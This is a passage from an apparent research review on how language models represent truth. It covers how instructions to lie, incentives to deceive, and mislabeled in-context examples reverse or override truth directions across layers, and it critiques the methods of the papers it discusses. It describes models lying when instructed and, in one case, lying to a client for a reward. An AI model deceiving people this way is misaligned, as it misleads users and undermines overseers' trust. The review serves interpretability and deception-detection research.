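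They also tested whether the model uses the premise's position along the truth direction. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they shifted the premise's activations towards "false" and used a probe to measure the later hypothesis along the same direction. The probe's probability that a hypothesis was true fell by up to about ten percentage points when the premise supported it, and rose when the premise contradicted it. A sentence's position along the truth direction therefore has some causal influence on the probe's reading of a later sentence. The experiment doesn't establish how much that reading influences what the model writes, because the final measurement came from the probe.

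### How a passage changes the angle and length

With longer passages, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured geometry instead of probe scores. They instructed four models to support or refute a statement, with and without a passage before it, and kept only statements where the model complied all four times. For each statement k, they took the activations just before the completion and subtracted:

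vₖ = aₖ(true completion) − aₖ(false completion)

They then measured the angle between this vector with the passage and the same vector without it, and compared their squared lengths. In early layers the two vectors were roughly perpendicular. In Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, the angle began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, it was smallest at layers 20 to 25. The angle usually levelled off after that, but in every model except SmolLM3 it rose again for political fact-checks and for passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training.

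A passage usually lengthened the vector most in the middle layers. At the final layer, Llama's vectors were significantly longer with a passage on seven of eight datasets, while results for the other models were mixed. In Llama and Mistral, a relevant passage tended to turn the vector further than random text did, while in the two smaller models it mostly lengthened the vector. Size may not be the cause of this difference, since each of the four models comes from a different family. Passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge had the clearest effect. In Llama's final layer, they turned the vector 22 degrees further than strings of random characters did, while passages that agreed with stored knowledge turned it 2 degrees further. Dense legal text about corporate lobbying often had no more effect on the angle than random text.

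These numbers measure how a passage changes the model's representation of an answer it has been told to give. That representation may include the answer's truth, but Adarsh and colleagues' method can't isolate it. The true completion is the supporting one for a true statement and the refuting one for a false statement. Changing a statement's label therefore reverses vₖ both with and without the passage, which leaves the angle and the length ratio the same. Every result would be the same if all the truth labels in the data were wrong.

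The absolute angles also need caution. Each is an average of angles calculated for individual statements, so noise can make it large even when the shared direction hasn't moved. For example, if each vector is a shared direction plus perpendicular noise of the same length, independent between the two prompts, every pair will be about 60 degrees apart. Comparisons between kinds of passage are more reliable than the angles themselves, but neither the angle nor the length consistently tracked changes in the model's probabilities for "True" and "False".

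### When a readout ought to move

A good measure of belief has to respond to evidence, even when that evidence is wrong. If a passage reports that a company has replaced its chief executive, for example, the old name's score should change. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that we should judge an update by the support available when the model makes it, since a credible source can be wrong and an unsupported guess can be right. By that standard, a readout that follows a well-sourced but mistaken passage is working properly, while one that follows a user's bare opinion has shifted on very little evidence.

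Accuracy on isolated facts can't test this. Schouten and colleagues argue that probes should be judged on coherence once there is more than one sentence. Coherence is also one of the four criteria that the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), along with accuracy, uniformity and use. A probe's output can be coherent whether it takes the prompt's premises as given or relies on the model's own knowledge. In either case, it is incoherent for random letters to change the output, or for a premise that the prompt has just denied to increase the probe's confidence. Schouten and colleagues conclude that current truth probes don't justify saying that a model believes something. They accept that the fault could be in the model instead of the probes, though several probing methods gave similar results.

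Retraining the probe helps show whether the fault lies in the probe or the model. When a question precedes a simple fact, the old probe may fail while a new one separates true from false about as well as before. In that case, the model's activations still distinguish the statements, and the old probe just doesn't work on the new prompt. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller and colleagues altered statements so that they looked less and less like familiar text. They argue that if even a probe trained on the altered statements does badly, the problem is more serious because the model's knowledge is itself fragile.

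An instruction to lie contains no evidence about where Paris is, so a sound measure of the model's belief should not change under it at all, whereas a measure of the answer the model is about to give should reverse. How surprising it is for the truth direction to move depends on which prompts are compared. Nearly perpendicular directions would be unremarkable between a bare sentence and a lie instruction that ends in "Answer:", because an honest question with the same ending produces them too. If the prompts are two questions that end the same way and differ only in asking for honesty or for lies, the right baseline is the high similarity that Poulis and colleagues found among harmless questions, and even a moderate change in direction would need explaining.

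## What an instruction to lie does, layer by layer

Several research groups have run this fairer comparison, giving models the same true-or-false question under two prompts that differ mainly in whether they call for honesty or lies. In models that obey, a truth direction learned under the honest prompt still works under the lying prompt in the earlier layers, then reverses in the later ones. The reversal is more striking than the early agreement but is weaker evidence, because a model that gives the opposite answer has to represent that answer somewhere before its output.

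### One question under two instructions

Yang and colleagues ask Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether the statement "Antananarivo is a name of a country" is true. It is false, since Antananarivo is the capital of Madagascar. The model answers "False" with an ordinary system prompt and "True" when the system prompt is "Lie on the following question".

The instruction comes first, so every later token can attend to it. A few formatting tokens follow the statement, ending the user's turn and opening the model's. The model predicts its answer at the last of these tokens, which is where researchers who study instructed lies usually take their readings.

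*Can LLMs Lie?* studies the same model on open questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?". The researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens, a few layers at a time, and checked whether the model still lied. They found that information about the subject, "Australia", reaches the formatting tokens around layer 10, and the instruction to lie reaches them around layers 11 and 12. The result then passes to the last token at about layer 13. The logit lens shows wrong answers such as "Sydney" at the formatting tokens, before the reply has begun. Setting just 12 of the 1,024 attention heads to zero reduced lying to about the rate at which the model gets such questions wrong by accident.

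To lie on a true-or-false question, the model only has to reverse a judgement, but an open question has many possible lies, so the model has to find one. The formatting tokens may contribute less in the Antananarivo case.

### Getting models to lie

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) needed considerable effort to make Llama-2-70b-chat lie. They took Azaria and Mitchell's statements and kept only those that a smaller model from the same family classified correctly with more than 85% confidence, so that wrong answers would not reflect ignorance. When told to lie, the 70B model often output "False" immediately but put filler words before "True", which distorted any measurement based on the next token. The researchers therefore wrote the start of the reply themselves, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". With such openings, their best lying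 prompts brought accuracy below 5%, while honest prompts reached 95% or more.

The wording of the instruction mattered too. When one prompt instructed the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, it still got 81% of the science statements right. A prompt that had the same opening but described the model as a lying and deceitful AI brought this down to 4%. So the prompts that work may do more than swap two output words, and we can't assume that they affect the inside of the model as a simple swap would.

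Long and colleagues' results don't support their claim that all the models they tested readily follow deceptive instructions. The table gives the percentage of statements each model judged correctly.

| Model | Simple statements, told to be truthful | Simple statements, told to deceive | Negated statements, told to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 10 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99 | 60 | 69 |
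| Gemma-2-2B | 95 | 49 | 57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 16 | 44 |
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 92 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97 | 79 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94 | 60 | 69 |

A model that always lied as instructed would score near 0. Mistral-7B barely changed its answers to simple statements, and the larger Llama followed the instruction much less than the smaller one. Gemma-2-2B scored 49%, which is what a model would score by giving the same answer every time. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B lied reliably, and both lied much less on statements containing "not". Long and colleagues chose these two for their work on activations, so their activation results describe the most compliant models in the set.

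### Where Llama-2-70b-chat changes over

Campbell and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of every attention head in Llama-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers of 64 heads, at the last token before the answer. For each head, they trained one probe under an honest prompt and another under a lying prompt, then tested each probe under the other prompt. Up to about layer 23, many probes were still around 90% accurate under the other prompt, and the honest and lying probes had similar weights. In later layers, many probes labeled the statements backwards, with accuracy as low as 10%, and the honest and lying weights pointed in nearly opposite directions.

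To find out which layers cause the lie, Campbell and colleagues copied activations from honest runs into lying runs, five layers at a time, over the last 25 tokens. Patching all 320 attention heads in layers 19 to 23 this way raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. They then left each head out of the patch in turn, testing on 50 science statements. Only 46 heads lowered the patched model's accuracy when left out. Patching just those 46 raised accuracy on science statements to 83%, higher than patching all 320, perhaps because some of the other heads make the correct answer less likely.

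Patching the same 46 heads worked less well on other topics. With the same prompts, accuracy was 72% on statements about companies and 69% on cities, but 46% on chemical elements and 40% on inventions. The honest model managed only 65% on elements, so there was little accuracy to restore, but it scored 81% on inventions. Results around 40% or 50% may mean that the patch stopped the model from lying without making it answer correctly, because a model that gave every statement the same answer would do about as well. With a different lying prompt and a different opening, patching these heads gave between 89% and 99% accuracy on all six topics. The heads therefore matter under more than one prompt, but how completely they control the answer depends on the wording.

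Much of the computation behind the lie happens before the last token. When Campbell and colleagues patched the 46 heads at the last token alone, accuracy on science statements reached only 9%. Patching the last 5 or 10 tokens gave 35%, and patching the last 15 gave 70%. The opening they wrote for the model's reply takes up roughly a dozen tokens, so the jump between 10 and 15 tokens falls near the end of the user's turn. This is about where *Can LLMs Lie?* found the lie forming in a much smaller model.

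Campbell and colleagues suggest that what has reversed could be a "truth" bit, an "intent" bit, or something tied to the answer tokens. They also measured how much each layer's attention output directly favors "True" over "False" in the final prediction, which narrows the possibilities a little. Layers before 40 contributed almost nothing, and layers 45 to 75 contributed most of the effect. So the reversal around layer 23 comes long before attention starts to directly favor one answer word, although the model could already represent the coming answer in some more abstract form.

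### Separate probes and sparse features

Long and colleagues trained separate probes for truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The deceptive prompt told the model that it was dishonest and should assess the statement "incorrectly". On simple statements and their negations, probe accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma under every prompt. They infer that the model retains the facts despite the instruction, and conclude that a single plane through the middle-layer activations predicts the answer under all three prompts.

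Training a new probe for each prompt can't test for a shared plane, because a probe trained on the deceptive prompt would be equally accurate whether its direction was the same as the honest probe's, opposite to it or perpendicular to it. The test would have required applying one prompt's probe to another prompt's activations, as Campbell and colleagues did.

The deceptive probe's labels were the answers the prompt asked for, not the ones the model gave. These differ for the 44% of negated statements that Gemma-2-9B still answered correctly under this prompt. A probe that does well on those statements tracks their truth (with the labels swapped) better than it tracks the model's output. This is decent evidence that the activations still contain information about truth, though it doesn't show the direction along which the model encodes it.

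Long and colleagues then turned to sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation x from a long list of features f(x), almost all of them zero at any one time:

x ≈ W f(x) + b

Each column of W is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of f(x) measures how strongly that direction is present. For Llama, f(x) has about 128,000 features per layer, while the activation x has 4,096 numbers, so each feature can specialise. Ideally, a feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a type of instruction, whereas a single entry of x would mix many.

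For each layer, they averaged every feature over a whole dataset under each prompt and compared the averages. One measure was the overlap between the sets of active features, A under one prompt and B under the other:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In Llama, the deceptive averages moved sharply away from the truthful ones between layers 10 and 16. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 and an overlap above 0.80. Gemma's shift came later, mostly between layers 16 and 32, so "early to middle layers" describes Llama better than Gemma.

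These averages are poorly suited to finding a reversal of truth. If a feature is active whenever the model is about to answer "True", then in a dataset with equal numbers of true and false statements, it is active for the true half under honesty and for the false half under lying. Its average is the same in both cases, so the averages would not show even a complete reversal. They do show any feature that responds to the instruction itself, regardless of the statement. The individual features that Long and colleagues single out fit this description. One at layer 16 is active almost only under the truthful prompt, and another at layer 32 almost only under the deceptive one. Their result fits a constant shift, and it shows at which depth the model represents the instruction to deceive.

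The Llama autoencoders came from the base model, before chat training, while the activations came from the instruction-tuned version. The autoencoders may therefore lack features for following a system prompt, which is the behavior in question. Long and colleagues also ran no causal tests, so we don't know whether changing the autoencoder features would change the answers.

### From parallel to nearly opposite

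Yang and colleagues compared the honest and lying truth directions at every layer, using 156 differently worded instructions to lie. Their main model was again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two directions start nearly parallel, begin to turn apart at about layer 9, and become perpendicular and then nearly opposite.

*Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had described the same sequence in Llama-2-7b-chat and in larger models from the Llama, Gemma and Yi families. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* also describes three stages of lying in 20 chat models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

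To put a number on the turn, Yang and colleagues took the cosine similarity c at each layer and found the largest drop from any layer i in the first half of the model to any layer j in the second half:

r = max (cᵢ − cⱼ)

This can reach 2, for a change from parallel to exactly opposite. They also shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times and recomputed r each time to see how often random labels give a drop that large.

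| Task | Average r | Shuffles with as large a drop |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.447 | under 0.01% |
| Taking another person's viewpoint | 1.402 | under 0.01% |
| Sycophancy | 1.162 | 63% |
| Hallucination | 0.881 | 0.03% |

If the early similarity is close to 1, an r of 1.447 puts the lowest late value at about −0.45, which is an angle of 117 degrees. "Nearly opposite" therefore describes the clearest prompts better than the average one. (In the equation with an invariant and an instruction-signed component, this corresponds to a k of about 1.6.)

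In the viewpoint task, Alice and Bob sit facing each other with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to say which side the plant is on for Bob. The direction that separates left from right reverses in the same way as the truth direction does in the lying task. The model has worked out a different answer from the same facts, without changing its belief about where the plant is. The reversal in the lying task may mean only that the model has done the same there.

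The sycophancy result is much weaker than the paper suggests. Yang and colleagues report the same two stages, based on the similarity at each layer, but shuffled labels gave an equally large drop in similarity more than half the time. The sycophancy prompts are also a problem because the user states a wrong opinion in them, such as "I believe the statement is True" after a false statement. The word "True" or "False" in that opinion is always the opposite of the right answer, so a direction computed from these prompts can partly reflect text that the model has just read. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth do poorly on sycophantic lies, so something does seem to change under sycophancy, but the similarity measure doesn't establish that the change is a rotation.

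Yang and colleagues used hallucination as a case where the truth direction should not turn. They compared statements that the model judged correctly in at least 8 of 10 attempts with statements that it got wrong in at least 8 of 10. In the second group, true and false statements separated less cleanly and formed curved shapes instead of two clusters, so the researchers argue that a single direction means little there. They found no consistent turn from parallel to opposite. The drop was smaller than in the other tasks but still far larger than with shuffled labels, so hallucination shows a weak version of the effect.

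### Heads that carry the instruction

Yang and colleagues took attention heads' average outputs from lying runs and patched them into honest runs. The answer and the truth direction moved together, which they interpret only as a sign of a common cause. They used 20 of the lie prompts, with up to 100 examples each. The heads with the largest effect on the answer are in layers 13 to 15.

Patching in averages is more informative than copying each head's exact output, because an average over many statements carries the instruction to lie but very little about whether Antananarivo is a country. If patching in the average pushes the answer away from the truth for both true and false statements, later parts of the model must be combining the instruction with a fact that is still available to them. Part of the effect could be damage, because replacing a head's output also removes whatever it carried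 about the statement. Damage alone should weaken the honest answer, but there is no obvious way it could reverse the truth direction.

### Following single answers

A direction computed from averages can't show what happens on one question, so Yang and colleagues tracked individual trials through the layers along three directions: true against false, honest instruction against lying instruction, and successful lie against failed lie. The trials' paths start close together and begin to separate at about layer 9. Failed lies group with successful lies along the second direction but follow honest answers along the third.

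A simple classifier used these paths to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 77% on lie prompts it had not seen in training, which suggests that some of what it learned is specific to the wording. The failures were also unevenly spread, with 6 of the 156 prompts producing no lies at all, so the third direction may partly reflect which prompts and statements tend to fail.

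Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on lies that nobody had asked for. In one example, the model plays a legal assistant who earns a reward if the client picks the expensive service, although the cheaper one suits the client better. When asked whether the expensive service is the best choice, the model says yes. The truth direction also turned across the layers in these cases. A classifier trained on them was 82% accurate on new ones. Accuracy was 68% when a classifier trained on instructed lies was tested on uninstructed ones, and 76% the other way round, so the two kinds of lying share only part of their pattern.

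*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares two directions from honest to deceptive responses in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one for instructed deception and one for deception that only an incentive encouraged. Averaged over the tokens of the response, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. At the last token of the prompt, the figures were 0.05 and 0.01. A probe trained on uninstructed deception at that token reached only 53% accuracy on other examples of uninstructed deception. These are deception directions and not truth directions, but the true-or-false experiments also take their measurements at the last token before the answer, and a probe may find little to read there when a model lies without instructions and at greater length.

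### How much of the reversal the answer forces

Yang and colleagues kept only the trials where the model followed its instructions. This is reasonable for studying lying, but it also guarantees part of the result.

Take the last layer. The model prefers "True" to "False" when u · x > 0, where x is its vector at the answer position and u is the difference between the unembedding vectors for the two words (with the fixed weights of the final normalisation included). On honest trials that the filter keeps, every true statement gives a positive value and every false statement a negative one. The truth direction, which is the average for true statements minus the average for false ones, therefore satisfies

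u · (μ⁺ − μ⁻) > 0

On lying trials that the filter keeps, every true statement leads to "False" and every false one to "True", so

u · (μ⁺ − μ⁻) < 0

The two truth directions have to disagree along u, whatever the model believes and however it produces the lie. But u is only one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and they could agree everywhere else. An angle of 117 degrees between them means that they disagree more than they agree overall, which doesn't follow from the algebra.

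The evidence on obedience fits a reversal that depends partly on the answer. When Yang and colleagues dropped the filter, the average r fell from 1.448 to 1.291, and on the 6 prompts where the model failed to lie it was 1.030. (Even noise would give a positive r, because r is the largest of 256 differences between layers.) *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs* reports that Qwen-1.8B-chat never lied when told to, and that its honest and lying directions stayed almost parallel to the last layer. Reading the instruction was evidently not enough to turn the direction. The post proposes that the angle between the two directions could predict whether a model is able to lie. But if late layers carry the answer, the angle predicts this partly because it already measures whether the model is lying.

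The hallucination task gives a rough check on how much the answer word contributes. There, too, the model says "False" to true statements and "True" to false ones, so the same disagreement along u should appear, but the drop was smaller and less regular than in lying. This suggests that the reversal under a lie instruction involves more than the answer word. The comparison is loose, because the known and unknown statements were different sentences.

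Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, controls for the answer word more directly. The system prompt gives the value of an access flag, 0 or 1, and the model has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Each question assigns random letters to the two values, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so across many trials the letter the model outputs is unrelated to the flag's true value. If late reversal came only from the output word, it should disappear in this experiment.

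A probe trained on ally trials still reversed almost completely on rival trials at the last layer, with an AUROC of 0.015 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.019 in Qwen2.5-14B when both models had instructions to deceive. So the models represent the false value they are supposed to report, and not just the letter that stands for it. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 at the same layer, so the true value was there too. This is what the answer-variable account predicts. However, the prompt states the fact outright, so the joint probe may be reading a leftover copy of the prompt rather than something the model has recalled or worked out.

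Jayabahu also found that the reversal can depend on the system prompt used to train the honest probe. In a version where Llama-3.1-8B answered with the digit itself, one probe was trained under the same system prompt used for testing and another under a different prompt. Both were perfectly accurate on ally trials. On the same rival trials, where the model lied about 80% of the time, the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986. Honest examples can't distinguish the two probes, because the truth and the required answer are the same in all of them. A reversal in a truth probe may therefore reflect the choice of training prompt as much as the model.

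### What the early agreement shows

Campbell and colleagues found that probes trained on honest prompts also classified statements correctly on lying prompts through roughly the first quarter of Llama-2-70b-chat's layers. At those depths, the model had judged the statement correctly and encoded the result in much the same way as it does when it is going to tell the truth. A model could in principle lie without doing this. To answer "True" about Antananarivo, it could represent the false statement as true from the start, or not work out its truth at all.

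The model also seems to use this information. Campbell and colleagues erased the information about truth that a linear probe could read from the last 15 tokens, five layers at a time. Most of these edits made little difference to the answers, whether the prompt told the model to be honest or to lie. The largest effects came from layers 19 to 23, where patching had also worked best, and from layers 25 to 29.

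Agreement between the honest and lying directions is meaningful only at layers where probes can read truth. Both prompts contain the same statements, and the true ones differ from the false ones in accidental ways, such as which cities they mention. These differences are the same under both prompts, so even at a layer that doesn't represent truth, the two directions will have a cosine similarity near 1. Probe transfer to new statements is a better test, because a probe that had learned only accidental differences would do no better than guessing.

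In the smaller models, only a short range of layers may pass this test. Yang and colleagues place the start of the rotation at about layer 9 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the layer-by-layer results of Long and colleagues for the same model, a probe along the general truth direction was 53% accurate at layer 8, 59% at layer 9 and 78% at layer 14 under the truthful prompt, and almost equally accurate under the deceptive one. *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs* reports that in Llama-2-7b-chat, true and false statements separate at layers 13 to 14 and the rotation starts at layers 13 to 15. So at the answer position, the directions may begin to diverge soon after truth becomes readable. Yang and colleagues describe two stages, in which the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it. Their true and false statements did separate well before the rotation was complete, but the boundary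 between the stages is probably less sharp than their description suggests.

Probing the last token of the statement might show the first stage more clearly. Poulis and colleagues could read truth there from layer 4 onward in the same 8B model, for plain facts without a question. An instruction to lie in the system prompt comes before that token and could still affect it, so researchers would have to probe the token under both prompts.

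The early agreement is evidence against one version of the changed-belief account, in which the instruction prevents the model from representing the truth in the first place. It doesn't rule out a change in later layers. By layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model could have overwritten its representation of the truth, or kept it and added a representation of the answer it will give. Either is consistent with the correct reading at layer 12.

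## How false examples in the prompt override a correct early answer

If a prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers, a model will often continue the pattern, even without an instruction to lie. This is a case of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) found that when the examples are false, a model's middle layers often favor the right answer more than its final layer does.

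### Six mislabeled examples

One of their tasks asks the model to sort objects into plants or vegetables, sports, and animals. A prompt for it could contain these lines:

```
tomato: sport
hockey: animal
horse: plant/vegetable
garlic: sport
tennis: animal
cow: plant/vegetable
beet:
```

All six labels are wrong in a consistent way, with plants always labeled "sport" and sports always labeled "animal". The model makes its prediction at the colon after "beet". In a middle layer, the logit lens at that colon tends to rank "plant/vegetable" above the other labels. In later layers, some attention heads at the colon attend back to the word "sport" after "tomato" and "garlic" and add support for it to the residual stream. With enough examples, "sport" can become the top prediction. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking, because the model would have done better if it had stopped at an earlier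 layer.

The heads have to pick out the labels that follow tomato and garlic, not those that follow hockey or cow. This requires the model to have already classified beet with tomato and garlic. The wrong answer therefore seems to depend on a correct classification of beet, which suggests that the examples don't simply make the model misclassify it.

### Where right and wrong examples diverge

Halawi and colleagues tested eight pretrained models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, all from 2023 or earlier, and instruction-tuned versions of three of them. Their 14 datasets covered sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, topics and whether one sentence follows from another. For each model and dataset, they built 1,000 prompts with up to 40 examples each. In the permuted condition, each class always had the same wrong label, as in the beet prompt. Another condition used random labels, and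 a third used half correct and half permuted labels.

The models were scored by calibrated accuracy. On a task with two labels, an answer counts as right if the true label gets a higher probability than its median across the dataset, so a general preference for one word doesn't hide the model's ability to tell the labels apart. With 40 examples, permuted labels lowered the calibrated accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by 28 percentage points compared with correct labels. Random labels lowered it by 15 points and half-correct labels by 12. GPT-J was at least partly following the permuted labels, since on tasks with more than two classes it chose the label that the permutation called for about twice as often with 40 examples as with none.

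Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to measure accuracy at each layer. Accuracy with correct and permuted examples was similar in early layers, then diverged. The researchers define the critical layer as the one where the gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, accuracy diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It diverged at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and at layers 13 to 17 in Llama-2-7B.

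To see which components lowered the accuracy, the researchers zeroed the outputs of the late layers, then of only the late attention heads, then of only the late MLPs. The table gives average calibrated accuracy in percent.

| Model | Permuted, full model | Permuted, late layers zeroed | Permuted, late heads zeroed | Permuted, late MLPs zeroed | Correct, full model | Correct, late layers zeroed |
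|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

In GPT-J, removing everything after layer 16 raised accuracy by 10 points, and removing only the attention heads in those layers raised it almost as much. This would make sense if the later layers copy wrong labels from the examples, since only attention can move information between positions. In GPT-NeoX, the average gain was 0.9 points with a standard error of about 1.5, which is no clear effect. The choice of cut-off may be part of the reason, since the table uses layer 32, but stopping at layer 27 beat the full model on 14 of 16 datasets, counting two toy tasks.

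Even in GPT-J, false examples make the early answer less accurate, and the late layers then make it worse. With the late layers removed, the model still did 16 points worse after permuted examples than after correct ones, which is more than half of the original gap. The wording of the prompt also matters. On a set of film reviews, GPT-J's accuracy rose and then fell across the layers under 10 of 15 prompt formats, and four of the others showed no such pattern.

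Even with correct examples, stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets, so false examples don't cause all of the accuracy loss in later layers. Showing that they have an effect therefore requires comparing accuracy with false examples to accuracy with correct ones.

### Heads that copy the wrong label

Halawi and colleagues looked for what they call false induction heads. An ordinary induction head continues repeated text. If "Llama" came before "0" earlier in the prompt, the head raises the probability of "0" when "Llama" appears again. A false induction head does something similar with classes of input instead of exact words. It has three defining properties:

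- It is label-attending, meaning that its attention concentrates on the labels of earlier examples.
- It is class-sensitive, so it attends to labels that followed inputs of the same class as the current one.
- It is label-promoting, which means that it raises the probability of the labels it attends to.

The first two properties go into a single prefix-matching score. For a current input x and earlier labels yᵢ, the score of head h is

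PMʰ = Σ(same class) Attʰ(x, yᵢ) − [1 / (L − 1)] Σ(other classes) Attʰ(x, yᵢ)

where Attʰ(x, yᵢ) is the attention from the current input to the label yᵢ, and L is the number of possible labels. Say a head in the beet prompt puts 0.3 of its attention on each of the two "sport" labels and 0.05 on each of the other four labels. (These numbers are made up.) Its score is 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that spread its attention evenly over all six labels would score 0.

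Halawi and colleagues computed the scores only on the toy sorting task, where the scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers. The researchers then set the outputs of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, to zero. Across the 14 real datasets, this closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted examples. It also closed 31% of the gap for random labels and 15% for half-correct ones. Removing five random heads instead widened both of these last two gaps on average.

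A gap can also shrink because accuracy with correct examples falls. That accuracy fell by only 1.3 points on average, but by 6 points on the hate-speech dataset Ethos, where the drop may account for some of the apparent improvement. Zeroing a head can also disrupt later layers by giving them activations unlike any they normally receive. Halawi and colleagues suggest using each head's average output instead in future work.

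They checked the third property separately by applying the logit lens to each head's output. The five heads raised the permuted label's score, before conversion to probabilities, by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04. So these heads promote the false label, though more than half of the gap must have other causes.

### Adding one to every sum

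Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found a related mechanism in arithmetic. They gave models sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", then asked for "3+3=". A model that follows the pattern answers 7. All six models learned to do this to some extent, and Llama-3 (8B) and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples. The test answers never appeared among the examples, so the models couldn't succeed by copying a number.

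Ye and colleagues traced the extra one through Gemma-2 (9B) with path patching, a form of activation patching that follows an effect along chosen connections between components. They found three groups of heads:

1. Previous-token heads work at each example's answer and attend to the equals sign before it. At "1+1=", the model has prepared to output 2, but the next token is 3. Ye and colleagues think that these heads register the mismatch.
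2. Function induction heads work at the last equals sign. They attend back to the example answers and carry over the instruction to add one.
3. Consolidation heads in the last two layers seem to combine this with the rest of the computation to produce the final answer.

The function induction heads have the same role as the false induction heads in the beet prompt, but they carry an operation instead of a label. Each head contributes a different part of the operation. For example, one promotes the next number up, and another suppresses the number below. When Ye and colleagues added the outputs of nine such heads to a prompt that only asked the model to repeat a number, the outputs together favored the next number.

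With 16 examples, Gemma-2 gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the six main function induction heads with the outputs those heads produced on ordinary sums. The model then gave the correct sum 100% of the time. Replacing six random heads changed little. The ordinary sum was evidently still available in the model, although the replacement outputs could also have pushed it towards normal addition.

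The same six heads help with tasks where following the examples is useful. Ye and colleagues tested the model on adding two instead of one, shifting the letters of multiple-choice answers, a cipher that moves each letter two places down the alphabet, and addition in base 8. Replacing the heads' outputs lowered accuracy on all four tasks and moved the model back towards the ordinary version of each. The model could still partly do the shifted answers and the cipher, so other heads must contribute there.

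Removing the heads had mixed effects on base-8 sums. When the base-8 answer differs from the ordinary one, the intact model adjusted the digits correctly in only 14% or 16% of cases, depending on the type of sum, and the model without the heads never did. When the two answers are the same, the intact model sometimes adjusted the digits unnecessarily, and removing the heads raised accuracy from 93% to 100%.

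This is a problem for the idea of making models more truthful by deleting the heads that copy false answers. A head that carries a rule from the examples to a new question will carry useful rules as well as harmful ones. Halawi and colleagues saw little damage when they gave GPT-J correct examples, but those tasks use labels in their ordinary meaning and don't require the model to learn an unusual rule. Their check could have missed the loss that Ye and colleagues found. (Ye and colleagues didn't delete the five GPT-J heads themselves, so the comparison relies on the similarity between the two mechanisms.)

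### Results on newer models

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports the closest recent replication, on six Pythia, Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Liu used eight examples all labelled the same, such as "cat", and then tested descriptions of dogs. The models chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had balanced, correct labels.

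In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens favored "dog" almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, whether the examples were all "cat" or balanced. This rate fell to 0% by layer 14 with the all-"cat" examples and ended at 49% with the balanced ones. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

The measurement doesn't fully establish the first half of that conclusion. Every test item was a dog, so a middle layer that ranked "dog" above "cat" for any description would also score 100%. Liu confirmed that the final answers collapse in the same way when the labels are swapped, but this doesn't show whether the middle layers can distinguish the two animals. The patching results are better evidence that attention causes the override. Copying attention outputs from runs with balanced examples into three layers of Pythia-1B raised the probability of "dog"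 from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 measured with balanced examples. In Llama-3.2-1B, recovering 89% required patching five layers.

Liu zeroed the heads in Pythia-1B that most strongly promoted the wrong label. The model still answered wrongly, and its accuracy with balanced examples fell. This is consistent with the concern about deleting heads and suggests that other components can take over the copying.

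Liu also replaced the labels with five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", mixed among the examples. Across four models, the nonsense words together received 42% to 67% of the probability, and "dog" received less than 0.2%. The examples contained no single wrong answer to copy, so Liu argues that the models limit their answers to words that have appeared as labels. False induction heads, as Halawi and colleagues define them, can't easily explain this result, because the nonsense labels had no consistent connection to the classes.

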